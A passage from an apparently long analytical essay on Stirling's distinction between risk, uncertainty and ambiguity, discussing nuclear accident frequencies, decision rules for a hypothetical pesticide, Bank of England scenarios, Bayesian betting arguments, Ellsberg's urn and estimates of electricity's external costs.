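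Modelled rates of core melt also vary widely between reactors. Rose and Sweeting cite American and German studies whose average rates ranged from one in 250,000 reactor-years to about one in 2,900, and the higher rate is worse than the historical record. But if every reactor is unique, there are no comparable cases for checking a model, and the assessment fails one of the conditions for treating its result as risk. Leaving out Chernobyl is also easier to justify in hindsight than it would have been in 1985, before the accident. The reactors that melted at Fukushima were of a design by General Electric, the company that had calculated the one-in-a-million figure.

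Another reply is that the models and the record measure different things. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports specialists' view that the method is sound, but that most assessments cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant. A meltdown caused by a tsunami therefore does not disprove an assessment that left tsunamis out. Comparisons also confuse core damage with large releases, which are less common. Rose and Sweeting's interval for core melts runs from one in 13,548 to one in 1,442, so it includes one in 10,000, the highest of the typical modelled rates for core damage.

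This reply is correct about the engineers but hardly defends people who quote the total as the chance of an accident. Sornette and colleagues say that specialists have long thought of these assessments as a basis for technical discussion, not a measure of the true risk. In 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission declared the overall figures in its first large reactor study unreliable. Yet regulators set numerical targets, and Raju quotes a former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission who put the chance of an accident at "1-in-infinity". Some of the low figures do include external hazards. The American manufacturer Westinghouse included floods and earthquakes in its assessment of a newer reactor and concluded that they added little to the risk.

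The third defence is that the industry learns. After Three Mile Island, operators installed full simulators of their own control rooms, and since Fukushima, designers have worked on reactors that can cool themselves for longer without mains or generator power. Visualizing Energy says the frequency of core damage in the United States fell by a factor of five between 1992 and 2005. But no American power reactor melted down in those years, so the fall must be in the modelled frequency, which is the figure in dispute.

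Smaller accidents are a better test because there are more of them. In one set of 99 incidents, Rose and Sweeting find that the rate per reactor-year fell from 0.010 in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, while total operating experience grew more than 150-fold. They find no clear improvement in another set of only 16 incidents. Wheatley and colleagues use 174 accidents and find that the rate of costly ones began falling in the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl and then stayed roughly level. The typical accident has also become cheaper since about 1980, but the worst accidents have become much more damaging. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the damage in their data.

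Raju tests the learning argument by letting the accident rate fall steadily, by up to a factor of 50 over the industry's history, and still finds a probability of less than one in a billion that the manufacturers' figures for new reactors are right. Raju warns against taking such numbers literally, since they depend on the model's assumptions, and a new design might improve by more than a factor of 50. But confirming that from experience would take a very long time. At one large release in 1,000,000 reactor-years, 415 reactors would have to run for about 2,400 years before one would be expected.

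### How much of the charge survives

Stirling is right that the chance of a large release is higher than one in 1,000,000 per reactor-year, at least for the reactors that the world has run. His factor of 250 is less certain. It falls to 125 if Fukushima counts as one event, and to about 12 if the comparison also uses the less favourable modelled rate of one in 100,000. The accident record is not enough to calculate a reliable replacement, because the interval around one in 8,000 is very wide and the reactors changed over the period in which the accidents happened.

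Failures of pumps, valves and diesel generators belong in the risk cell, because engineers can test these parts thousands of times and combine the results to find a plant's weak points. The frequency of a large release from a whole reactor belongs under uncertainty, because neither the models nor the record gives a sound basis for a single figure.

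## Uncertainty, where outcomes are known but probabilities are not

A hazard such as a large reactor release can fall under uncertainty even when there is plenty of evidence about it. People can list the outcomes and agree on how to measure them, but the evidence supports several sets of probabilities without showing which is right or how much weight each deserves. An analyst who had the weights could average the sets into one and treat the problem as risk. Suppose one toxicologist puts the chance of an illness at 0.02 and another puts it at 0.10. Averaging them to 0.06 is a reasonable compromise if both have equally good records of prediction, but if neither has a record, the average is no better founded than the original figures.

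In his 2012 article on bioscience, Stirling accepts that people can assign probabilities under uncertainty, but denies that their calculations can yield a single objective value. He wants calculation to inform an assessment without determining it. He is stricter in *Inclusive deliberation and scientific expertise*, where he calls the techniques of risk assessment "by definition, not applicable". Some statisticians argue that a probability is always available, but that is a separate dispute.

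### How it differs from a wide error bar

A forecaster who gives a 90 per cent probability of between 2 and 30 millimetres of rain tomorrow is dealing with risk. The range is wide, but it has a probability attached, and anyone can check such forecasts over a few months, since about nine in ten of the ranges should contain the rain that falls.

Nobody can yet check a forecast of the hottest summer day at one British postcode in the 2090s. Climate scientists can run many models and plot the spread of the results, which looks like an error bar. But Smith and Stern (2011), in *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy*, warn that the spread shows only how much the models differ, and models can share a mistake. Any number of models based on Newton's laws would give the wrong orbit for Mercury. Astronomers who trusted those laws explained the discrepancy by claiming to have discovered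 a planet, Vulcan, that does not exist.

Smith and Stern use the word "ambiguity" for what Stirling calls uncertainty, and "imprecision" for what he calls risk. To tell the two apart, they ask whether a probability is robust enough to base a decision on. An expert can reasonably refuse to bet on her own estimate if she knows that next month's results could change it completely. The boundary is not sharp. A model may give good probabilities for the next twenty years and poor ones for the next eighty, so Smith and Stern suggest that modellers report how many of their simulations have entered conditions that the model cannot handle.

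People can be sure of some things without reliable probabilities. A coffee cup dropped from a great height onto a hard floor will shatter, although nobody can calculate the number of pieces. Smith and Stern are similarly confident that 6°C of warming would do extreme damage, and they reject the argument that governments may treat a danger as small because its probability is unknown.

### Where it comes from

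Open systems often produce uncertainty because something outside the model can change the result. The Bank of England's forecast of August 2021 badly underestimated the inflation of late 2022. *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), a speech by a member of the committee that sets the Bank's interest rate, attributes much of the error to global factors, including energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Bank's models would have predicted much of the inflation if its staff had known those prices in advance, but they could not have learned them from any amount of data on British wages and shops.

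Probabilities of rare events are hard to estimate because there are few cases to learn from. Four meltdowns are consistent with a very wide range of accident rates, and some decisions, such as those about global warming, have no earlier cases at all. Models can make up for the missing data only if they include the right mechanism. The engineers who built the early passenger jets did not understand metal fatigue well enough for their models to give a useful probability of when an airframe would fail.

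People are hard to predict partly because they respond to their circumstances in new ways. Taylor says the Bank's recent forecasts assumed that British households would spend more as the economy grew and interest rates returned to normal. Households kept saving, possibly because the pandemic, tariffs and war had made them cautious. People may also react to the forecast itself. If customers hear that their bank is likely to fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail.

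### Choosing without probabilities

Suppose a ministry has to decide whether to allow a new pesticide on all farmland, half of it, or none. The harm depends on how quickly the chemical breaks down in soil, which nobody has tested for long enough to know. Everyone agrees to measure both crop losses from pests and damage to rivers in millions of pounds.

| Harm (£ million) | Favourable conditions | Middling conditions | Bad conditions |
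|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Restrict | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Forgo | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Each column is a scenario, a consistent account of how things might turn out, with no probability attached. Companies also plan with scenarios. Royal Dutch Shell has used them for decades to identify the best and worst cases it might face, according to *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*. Shackle regarded Shell's method as the practical form of his own theory of surprise.

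Stirling suggests in *Nature* that experts set out what follows from different decision rules. Under the best-case rule, the ministry compares the lowest harm each option could cause and deploys the pesticide, because doing so might cause no harm. Under the worst-case rule, it compares the highest harms, which are 100, 40 and 30, and forgoes the pesticide. Economists call this rule maximin because, when options are compared by their benefits instead of their harms, it selects the one with the largest minimum benefit.

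Minimax regret requires more calculation. Regret is the difference between the harm an option causes and the least harm that any option would have caused under the same conditions. Under bad conditions, deploying causes a harm of 100 and the least harmful option causes 30, so deploying has a regret of 70.

| Regret (£ million) | Favourable | Middling | Bad | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
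| Restrict | 15 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Forgo | 30 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

The ministry then chooses to restrict, because that option has the smallest maximum regret. Stirling also mentions a "no regrets" strategy, which has to be the best choice, or close to it, under all conditions. That is a stricter test, and none of the ministry's options meets it.

Three reasonable rules have now given three different answers. Probabilities can overrule two of them. If the chances of favourable, middling and bad conditions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the average harm from deploying is:

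0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 14

The averages for restricting and forgoing are 19.5 and 30, so on average it is best to deploy.

### Testing the probabilities

Sensitivity testing means changing an assumption to see whether the answer changes. Here, the doubtful assumption is the probability of 0.1 for bad conditions. If the analyst raises it and keeps the other two probabilities in the same proportion to each other, deploying remains best up to about 0.18, restricting is best from there to about 0.56, and forgoing is best above that. The recommendation to deploy would therefore change if the probability were above about 0.18 instead of 0.1, which is a small difference for a chemical that nobody has studied for long.

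The method also shows which uncertainties deserve more research. For example, *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* combines two values for the number of people each case infects (2.2 and 3.0) with two values for the time between one case and the next (3 and 4.5 days), giving four runs of an epidemic model. If the projected epidemic changes much more with the number of people each case infects than with the timing, researchers should study that number first.

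In interval analysis, the analyst carries a range through the calculation. *A risk-based decision framework for policy analysis of societal pandemic effects* gives an example in which a probability of 45 per cent is replaced with "between 30% and 50%", which is wide enough to cover the views of a whole panel of experts. For the pesticide, suppose the experts will say only that the probability of bad conditions is between 0.05 and 0.30. The average harm is then between 9 and 33 if the ministry deploys, between 18 and 24 if it restricts, and 30 if it forgoes. Restricting is better than forgoing throughout the range, so a ministry that wants the lowest average can rule out forgoing, but it still cannot choose between deploying and restricting.

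Experts who otherwise disagree may find it easier to agree on an interval for a probability than on a single figure. Smith and Stern suggest asking climate scientists whether an outcome has a probability below, for example, half a per cent, and leaving the exact value open. The ministry could likewise ask whether the chance of bad conditions is below 0.18.

These methods have been around for a long time, but Kutej and Rass (2026) found that probabilistic methods still predominate in risk assessment and that many fields make little practical use of the alternatives. Their literature search, reported in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, started from about 370 publications.

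### What the rules assume

The table doesn't show which rule the ministry should follow, and each rule reflects an attitude to danger. The worst-case rule gives the same answer whether the chance of bad conditions is one in three or one in a million, which suits someone who would give up almost anything to avoid the £100 million loss. An official could choose that rule and present the result as analysis without mentioning the choice. Averaging also reflects an attitude to danger, because it treats a certain loss of £14 million as exactly as bad as a gamble that costs £14 million on average, although many people would much prefer the certain loss.

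Better evidence would not remove these differences. Smith and Stern mention a calculation, made before the first atomic bomb test, that found a nonzero chance that the explosion would destroy the Earth's atmosphere. People can honestly disagree about how small such a chance has to be to be acceptable, and about whether a climate target should offer a 50 per cent or a 95 per cent chance of success.

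Choosing which scenarios to list is also a judgement. If the analyst leaves out the column for bad conditions, deploying is the best choice under all three rules. If the analyst keeps that column and adds a year in which the chemical breaks down quickly but pests are four times as destructive, with harms of 0 for deploying, 60 for restricting and 120 for forgoing, the best choice under the worst-case rule becomes restricting. Forgoing looked safe only because the original table had no scenario in which pests got worse.

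Stirling recommends that advice show how the answer depends on such choices. It should present optimistic and pessimistic interpretations separately, each with the assumptions, disciplines, values or interests behind it. A pessimist might point out, for instance, that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is no harm. The advisers could tell the minister to deploy the pesticide if the aim is the lowest average loss and the probability of bad conditions is below about 0.18, to restrict it if the aim is to limit regret, and to forgo it if no loss above £30 million is acceptable. They would add that the advice to forgo it fails if pests could get much worse.

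This answers the charge of concealment well, because the minister can see the attitude to danger that goes with each option and has to take responsibility for choosing one. It deals less well with the problem of missing scenarios, because advisers can report how a result depends on a scenario only if somebody has thought to include it.

### The Bank of England's committee

Stirling's example of a body that gives this kind of advice is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, whose nine members set the UK's main interest rate. In 2010 he praised its reports for giving the contrasting recommendations of individual members and explaining why they differed. He asked why scientific committees do not normally do the same.

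He was probably too generous about the detail. Reuters reported that the Bank first set out individual members' views in November 2025. The change followed a review by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Bailey (2025), the Bank's governor, presented the change in his opening remarks, *Monetary Policy Press Conference*, as part of the response to the review.

The minutes of that meeting, the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025), record a case closer to what Stirling described. Five members voted to hold the rate at 4 per cent and four to cut it to 3.75. They had the same data and the same two scenarios, one in which inflation persisted and one in which weak spending brought it down faster. Catherine Mann took persistent inflation as her central case, while Alan Taylor gave more weight to the risk that inflation would fall too far.

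Some of the disagreement was about which mistake would be worse, a comparison similar to the one used in minimax regret. Clare Lombardelli found the weak-spending scenario compelling but voted to hold, because the Bank could easily cut later, whereas reversing a cut would damage its credibility. Taylor wanted a cut as insurance against a depressed economy, and noted that the Bank could still pause afterwards.

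Bernanke had also told the Bank to scrap its fan charts, which show a most likely path with bands of probability around it. MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* quotes his opinion that they have "weak conceptual foundations". In April 2026, after conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gave three scenarios instead of a central forecast. Inflation rose to a little over 3.5 per cent in two of them and to over 6 per cent in the third. The Bank worked out how interest rates might respond in each, but warned that these calculations assumed everyone knew which scenario was coming.

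Taylor thinks scenarios cannot replace a forecast, because they do not supply a baseline set of probabilities and the most likely outcome remains more informative. He also defends the fan chart because it shows people that a single predicted path is fragile, and he blames its poor reputation mainly on the figures that went into it. By July the Bank was again publishing a central projection, alongside scenarios.

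The committee has reached decisions despite disagreement. In November 2026 it voted eight to one to raise the rate to 4 per cent, and Mann, the dissenter, wanted a larger rise. Danske Bank's *Bank of England* (2026) notes that the members' statements still showed different views about what should happen next.

A committee on toxic substances would find this harder to copy. The Bank's committee has one agreed target, 2 per cent inflation, and its members make the decision themselves by majority vote. Scientific advisers usually report to a minister, who may want a single recommendation to point to if the decision goes wrong. The Bank's committee can also correct a mistake fairly quickly, as it met again six weeks after the vote of November 2025, whereas a pesticide can do lasting damage before anyone withdraws it.

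## Whether a probability can always be assigned

The ministry's pesticide decision fell under uncertainty because nobody had tested the chemical long enough to know how likely bad conditions were. Many statisticians and economists would reply that the officials could have found a probability by asking themselves how they would bet. Feduzi, Runde and Zappia (2014) explain in *De Finetti on uncertainty* that if the odds a person would accept reveal her probability for any event, nobody can tell risk from uncertainty. The bottom row of Stirling's table would then be empty.

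### The betting argument

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, both worked out the argument in the 1920s. According to *The subjective theory*, a chapter on their school, Ramsey wrote his paper in 1926, but it appeared only in 1931, after his death at the age of 26. De Finetti had published his version in 1930. The argument has four steps:

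1. A person's beliefs show in the bets she is prepared to make. Ramsey linked a probability of 1/3 to a willingness to bet at odds of 2 to 1.
2. For any event, there is a price at which she would as readily buy a bet on it as sell one. That price, as a fraction of the prize, is her probability.
3. If her prices break the rules of probability, someone can offer her a set of bets that she will accept one by one and lose money on whatever happens. Statisticians call this a Dutch book.
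4. A coherent person, meaning one whom nobody can trap in this way, therefore has a probability for every event.

Suppose one of the couple with the café would pay or accept £60 for a ticket that is worth £100 if the café makes a profit in its first year. She would also pay or accept £50 for a ticket that is worth £100 if it does not. Each price may look fair on its own, but a friend can sell her both tickets for £110:

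| | Café makes a profit | Café makes no profit |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on a profit, bought for £60 | gains £40 | loses £60 |
| Ticket on no profit, bought for £50 | loses £50 | gains £50 |
| Both tickets | loses £10 | loses £10 |

If her prices were £60 and £30, the friend would buy both tickets from her for £90 and collect £100. She avoids a certain loss only if the prices add up to £100, just as the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one. But £60 and £40 meet that condition, and so do £5 and £95, so the argument gives her no reason to prefer either pair.

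In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage put the argument in terms of preferences between actions. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his postulates acts as if she had a probability for every event. Under one postulate, she must rank all her options consistently. Under another, the sure-thing principle, she must choose between two options without regard to any circumstance in which they have the same result. If two bus routes both stop running in snow, the chance of snow is no reason to prefer one over the other.

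De Finetti applied probability to anything a person might be unsure of. In his 1974 preface, partly reprinted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*, he includes forgotten past events and even calculations that nobody has bothered to do, such as working out later digits of π. Harold Jeffreys, also a Bayesian (a statistician who treats probabilities as degrees of belief), disagreed about such calculations. He thought that the 10,000th digit of the number e either is a 5 or is not, and that our failure to calculate it does not make the probability 0.1.

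The weakest step is the second, which requires one price for both buying and selling. Keynes pointed out in 1921 that underwriters at Lloyd's of London would insure against practically any risk, but that this did not prove they knew the probabilities. An underwriter only needs a premium that exceeds the probable loss. *Review of risk and uncertainty concepts for climate change assessments* (Ha-Duong, 2012) gives the example of someone who buys a ticket for €30 that may win €100, then sells it for €50. An observer can infer only that she put her chance of winning between 0.3 and 0.5.

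A gap between the two prices does not expose the café owner to a Dutch book either. If she buys tickets on a profit at up to £40, sells them at £60 or more, refuses to trade in between, and treats tickets on no profit in the same way, no combination of bets will make her lose for certain. A Bayesian may answer that people cannot always refuse to trade, and that a ministry, for example, has to do something about the pesticide. But if the ministry restricts the chemical to keep its average loss low, an observer learns only that it puts the probability of bad conditions between about 0.18 and 0.56.

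### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that no probabilities can explain. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and you can bet on its colour:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
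| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

You first choose between the top two bets, then between the bottom two. Ellsberg found that people very often chose red over black, and then black or yellow over red or yellow. If they were maximising their chance of winning, the two choices would imply:

P(red) > P(black)

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

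Removing P(yellow) from both sides of the second line leaves P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first line. The contradiction holds whatever the size of the prize. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because within each pair both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow.

Ellsberg collected these answers by asking people what they would do. He did not run a controlled experiment, but he cites an almost identical one by John Chipman, which had similar results for a two-colour urn. The people Ellsberg asked included several of the best-known decision theorists of the time. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to Savage's postulates. Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully, while Howard Raiffa broke them by instinct and felt guilty about it. Savage also broke them, and stood by his choices when Ellsberg last tested him.

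There is a good argument that the common choices are a mistake. If the ball is yellow, both bets in either pair have the same result, and if it isn't, the second pair is the same as the first, so it is hard to see why adding a prize for yellow should reverse anyone's preference. Also, a person who is free to bet on either black or yellow can toss a coin to decide. Her chance of winning is then half of 60/90, or one third, whatever the mix, which is the same as betting on red. But this doesn't help someone who is offered only black, and a ministry with one pesticide to judge is in much the same position.

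On the other side, Ellsberg argues that people care about the quality of their information as well as about which outcome is more likely. He calls poor or conflicting information "ambiguity", which is not Stirling's sense of the word. A cautious person may have a best estimate and still want to know how badly she could do if it is wrong. Ellsberg suggests that she scores each bet by combining the two, with more weight on the estimate the more she trusts it. In his example, winning counts as 6 and losing as 0, her best estimate is one third for each colour, and she gives it a weight of only a quarter:

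| Bet | Average on her best estimate | Average on the worst mix of balls | ¼ × estimate + ¾ × worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Like most people, she chooses red and then black or yellow. If a few sample draws raise the weight on her estimate to three quarters, a bet on black scores 1.5 and a bet on red or yellow scores 3.5, closer to the scores of the bets she chose. Her behaviour is orderly, and Ellsberg, who admits to making the same choices, denies that anyone can simply dismiss it as irrational.

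Ellsberg also admits that the rule favours familiar options over new ones, perhaps even when the familiar ones are very risky. A regulator who followed it might keep an old pesticide known to harm rivers, because the amount of harm is well documented.

Ellsberg's urn is a strong counterexample to the claim that a reasonable person's choices always reveal her probabilities, but weaker evidence that she has none. The person in his example has made the obvious estimate of one third for each colour. She doesn't trust it enough to rely on it alone.

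### Using a set of probabilities

She could instead keep every estimate that fits the evidence. The probability of red is one third, that of black is anything from zero to two thirds, and that of yellow is the remainder. This is an imprecise probability, a set of distributions instead of a single one. Ha-Duong credits a 1991 book by Peter Walley with showing that Keynes's point about underwriters does not refute de Finetti's approach, since bets still reveal beliefs, but as ranges.

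Imprecise probabilities, which use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, are a middle position between Stirling and the Bayesians. Every distribution in the set obeys the ordinary rules of probability, which should satisfy a Bayesian, but nobody has to choose one. In these terms, there is risk when the evidence has narrowed the set to one distribution or a few very similar ones, and uncertainty when very different ones remain.

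Even a wide set of probabilities can support a firm conclusion. Ha-Duong cites Kriegler's 2005 work, which used imprecise probabilities to study climate change and concluded that warming this century was very unlikely to stay below 2°C without new policies. Other sets leave the decision open, as the ministry's range of 0.05 to 0.30 for bad conditions does. The ends of a range are also judgements. An expert who cannot choose between 0.10 and 0.15 may find it just as hard to choose between 0.30 and 0.35 as the upper end.

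There is some evidence that experts' own opinions are imprecise. An interviewer may ask experts to express their probabilities by dividing 100 chips among the possible outcomes. Ha-Duong reports that experts often feel uncomfortable doing this, and that when they rate each outcome separately, the figures do not always add up to 100 per cent. A strict Bayesian would ask them to correct the figures, but Ha-Duong thinks the experts may be unsure of their own probabilities.

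### From one person's probability to everyone's

In his 2012 article on bioscience, Stirling quotes the Bayesian objection that "it is always possible to obtain a probability". He accepts that calculations with subjective probabilities can be powerful if the analyst admits they are subjective. His position is therefore compatible with each person having a probability, and he objects only to the claim that a single objective value holds for everybody.

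The betting argument does not establish that further claim. Suppose the café owner prices a ticket on a profit at £60 and her partner prices it at £5. Both prices are coherent, but a friend could buy a ticket from the partner for £5, sell it to the owner for £60, and keep £55 whatever happens. If the couple share a bank account, they need to agree on a price to avoid this loss, and a ministry whose departments use different figures for the same danger has a similar problem. But any price would protect the couple as long as they both used it, so coherence gives a group a reason to agree on one figure but no reason to choose a particular one.

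Some Bayesians think the evidence determines the probability. According to Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes held that two rational people with the same information should ideally assign the same probabilities. This works for a die, because nothing distinguishes one face from another. It is harder to apply to the pesticide, because an analyst who lists good, middling and bad conditions might start by giving each a probability of one third, while another who lists only good and bad might start with one half.

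People who start with different probabilities can come to agree as they see more data. Suppose the toxicologist who put the chance of an illness at 0.02 holds that opinion as firmly as if she had seen one case in 50 patients, and the one who put it at 0.10 as if he had seen one in 10. If they then study ten new patients and none falls ill, her probability becomes 1/60, or about 0.017, and his becomes 1/20, or 0.05, which is still three times as high. If they instead study 1,000 patients and 40 fall ill, their probabilities become 41/1,050 and 41/1,010, or about 0.039 and 0.041, which are close enough for most purposes.

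Although the toxicologists use the same Bayesian method in both cases, risk differs from uncertainty in that there is enough evidence to override their starting opinions. If a ministry has to decide after ten patients, the answer it gets will depend heavily on which toxicologist it asks.

### What de Finetti said did not exist

In his 2016 chapter on precaution, Stirling also supports his own view with a phrase he attributes to de Finetti, writing that probabilities "do not exist" in the lower and right-hand parts of the table, which include every state except risk.

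When de Finetti wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", he meant objective probability, as he explains in the next sentences of the preface. He compares believing in it to believing in phlogiston, fairies and witches. His claim applies just as much to dice and motor insurance, which Stirling classes as risk. De Finetti also thought people could assign subjective probabilities to anything they were unsure about. On that view the lower row of Stirling's matrix is empty, which Stirling denies.

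Costa makes a similar complaint about a 2024 *Nature* essay by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who concluded that probability probably does not exist but that it is useful to act as if it does. According to Costa, de Finetti saw probability as the logic anyone must follow to keep their beliefs coherent, not as a useful fiction.

Stirling could have found better support elsewhere in de Finetti's work. Feduzi and colleagues argue that de Finetti accepted a distinction between risk and uncertainty for cases in which people sensibly disagree about a probability. In an earlier article, *De Finetti on the Insurance of Risks and Uncertainties* (2012), Feduzi, Runde and Zappia use evidence from underwriters to argue that such disagreement may help explain why insurers are reluctant to cover highly uncertain events. Under this distinction, motor insurance would count as risk because actuaries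 with the same records arrive at nearly the same figure. This is very close to what Stirling needs, and it doesn't require denying that individuals have probabilities.

### Holding people to their numbers

There is also a practical case for stating a probability, even a doubtful one. Dowie (2005), in *Research Implications of Science-Informed, Value-Based Decision Making*, argues that public decisions need transparent accountability, and that Bayesian analysis provides it by combining all the inputs coherently. Because officials often have to decide before the research is finished, Dowie wants scientists to supply their best current probabilities whether or not they have reached a firm conclusion.

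Numerical forecasts can also be scored. A common method squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. On a day that stayed dry, someone who gave rain a probability of 0.9 scores 0.81, and someone who gave it 0.6 scores 0.36. After a few hundred days, the scores show fairly clearly which forecasters to trust. A forecaster who only ever says that rain is "quite possible" cannot be scored this way, and so cannot use the scores to improve.

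Scoring works best for frequent events with quick results, which mostly belong under risk already. The council's hydrologists disagreed about whether the yearly chance of a severe flood was 0.005 or 0.02. If that chance stays constant, the first estimate implies a 90 per cent chance of no severe flood in the next twenty years, and the second implies a 67 per cent chance. Twenty years without a severe flood would therefore do little to settle the disagreement, and the council has to choose between the embankment and the bridge now.

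Ha-Duong describes a market in which people bet play money on how much carbon dioxide the air will contain in December 2030. The price opened in 2002 at the equivalent of about 440 parts per million, rose to about 470 by mid-2003 and later fell to about 456. Traders could correct their forecasts as they learned more, but they had to wait 28 years for the result. Ha-Duong doubts that such distant rewards give people much incentive to be accurate.

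People can criticize a probability in ways they can't criticize a vague warning, even if nobody can score it against outcomes. Colleagues can check whether it fits the official's other figures, and critics can ask what evidence would change it. If a minister deploys the pesticide to keep average losses low, she is acting as if the probability of bad conditions were below about 0.18, and she should have to say so.

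### Private belief and public justification

People who risk only their own money, like the café owner, can act on any coherent probability they like. De Finetti wrote that the reasons behind a probability may vary greatly and need not come from a precise criterion. But a minister cannot justify a 0.1 probability of bad conditions to people who live by the river by saying that it is her degree of belief, because they could believe it is 0.3 and be just as coherent.

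The distinction between risk and uncertainty is therefore still useful for describing what people can justify to each other. Under risk, anyone who accepts the evidence should accept a probability close to the official one, whereas under uncertainty reasonable people can study the same evidence and reach probabilities that are far apart. This matters most when those probabilities would lead to different decisions. If every toxicologist put the chance of bad conditions below 0.18, the ministry could minimise its average loss by deploying the pesticide, without deciding which of them was right.

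This version can be true even if everyone has a probability for everything, so the Bayesian objection does not refute it. It also fits Stirling's definition of uncertainty, which rules out only a single set of probabilities. But Stirling would have to withdraw some of his stronger statements, such as his claim in the 2016 chapter that addressing precaution in probabilistic terms is mistaken. Advisers could give the ministry several probabilities for bad conditions, say who holds each one and why, and mark 0.18 as the point at which the advice changes. That analysis would be probabilistic, and it would also show the minister the disagreement that Stirling does not want experts to hide.

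## Ambiguity, where people disagree about which outcomes matter

Stirling calls disagreement about which outcomes matter ambiguity. The two toxicologists who disagreed about the probability of an illness agreed on what the illness was. If one had counted every headache and the other only patients who needed a hospital, they could have reported different totals from the same records.

### Seven choices that people dispute

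In his 2016 chapter on precaution, Stirling names seven operations that people may go on disputing: selecting, dividing, bounding, measuring, ranking, interpreting and combining outcomes. An analyst has to perform all seven, knowingly or not, before the formula of risk assessment can produce a figure. For a coal-fired power station, they raise questions like these:

| Operation | A question about the power station |
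|---|---|
| Selecting | Does damage to the climate count? |
| Dividing | Are the deaths of miners and of people living downwind one outcome or two? |
| Bounding | Should the assessment start at the mine or at the furnace? |
| Measuring | Should the analyst count deaths or years of lost life? |
| Ranking | Is asthma today worse than flooding in 2100? |
| Interpreting | Is a job at the plant a benefit if the worker would have found another one anyway? |
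| Combining | Can cheap electricity for a city make up for dirty air in one village? |

People can still disagree about these questions after the event, as with the family's argument about their holiday. Even if doctors could identify everyone whose life the station's smoke had shortened, people could still argue over every row of the table. Stirling uses the phrase "contradictory certainties" for such disputes, since each side may be sure of its answer.

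Stirling notes in his 2012 article on bioscience that the dispute over GM crops also involves indigenous food cultures and the control of intellectual property. A toxicologist may find that a crop is safe to eat, while a farmer objects that a patent stops her from saving its seed. Both can be right, and another feeding trial would not resolve their disagreement.

Ellsberg's ambiguity is easier to remove than Stirling's, because the players could find out the mix of colours by tipping the balls out of the urn. If they disagreed about whether an orange ball counts as red or yellow, they would be facing ambiguity in Stirling's sense, and they could still disagree after seeing every ball.

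### How the regulator's question changes the answer

A regulator also has to decide which question to ask about a proposal. In *Nature*, Stirling lists several, including "what is best?", "is this safe?", "is this tolerable?" and "is this worse than what we have now?". He says the last is often the routine one. The choice of question can change the decision even when nobody disputes the evidence.

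For example, the economist David Pearce and his colleagues estimated the external costs of British electricity in 1992. An external cost is harm that falls on people outside a sale and that the price leaves out, such as illness from smoke. Sundqvist and Söderholm (2002), in *Valuing the Environmental Impacts of Electricity Generation*, convert the results to US cents per kilowatt-hour at 1998 prices. Wind comes to 0.09 cents, gas to 1.05, and coal to between 2.67 and 14.43. The lower coal figure appears to be for a new plant and the higher one for an old plant. If a company applies to build a new coal plant, the decision depends on the question:

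| Question | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Is this worse than what we have now? | 2.67 cents against 14.43 for an old coal plant | Approve |
| What is best? | 2.67 cents against 0.09 for wind | Refuse |
| Is this safe? | 2.67 cents against no harm at all | Refuse, and refuse wind too |
| Is this tolerable? | 2.67 cents against a limit that the regulator chooses | Approve if the limit is higher |

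In the 2012 article, Stirling adds the question "Do we need this?" A regulator who asks it might refuse every new plant and recommend insulating houses instead.

Comparing a proposed plant with existing ones is a weak test, because the dirtier the old plants are, the more harm a new one can do and still pass. It is still sometimes the right test, such as when the old plant will keep running unless the new one replaces it. Refusing the new plant then causes an extra 11.76 cents of harm per kilowatt-hour. The regulator may also have no power to order anyone to build wind turbines instead.

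### The energy cost studies

Many other studies gave very different figures from Pearce's. In *Limits to the value of external costs*, Stirling (1997) surveyed more than a decade of such results and found that they varied enormously and ranked the technologies in several different orders. He plotted 32 major studies of modern coal power on a scale from 0.01 to 1,000 cents per kilowatt-hour, marking those that took account of global warming, and republished the chart in 2001.

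Sundqvist and Söderholm's summary of the 63 studies that Stirling used in *Nature* contains 175 estimates, in US cents per kilowatt-hour:

| Technology | Estimates | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 36 | 0.004 | 6.38 | 67.72 |
| Oil | 20 | 0.03 | 9.11 | 39.93 |
| Gas | 31 | 0.003 | 2.62 | 13.22 |
| Nuclear | 21 | 0.0003 | 0.81 | 64.45 |
| Hydro | 16 | 0 | 0.32 | 26.26 |
| Wind | 18 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
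| Solar | 11 | 0 | 0.76 | 2.20 |
| Biomass | 22 | 0 | 2.68 | 22.09 |

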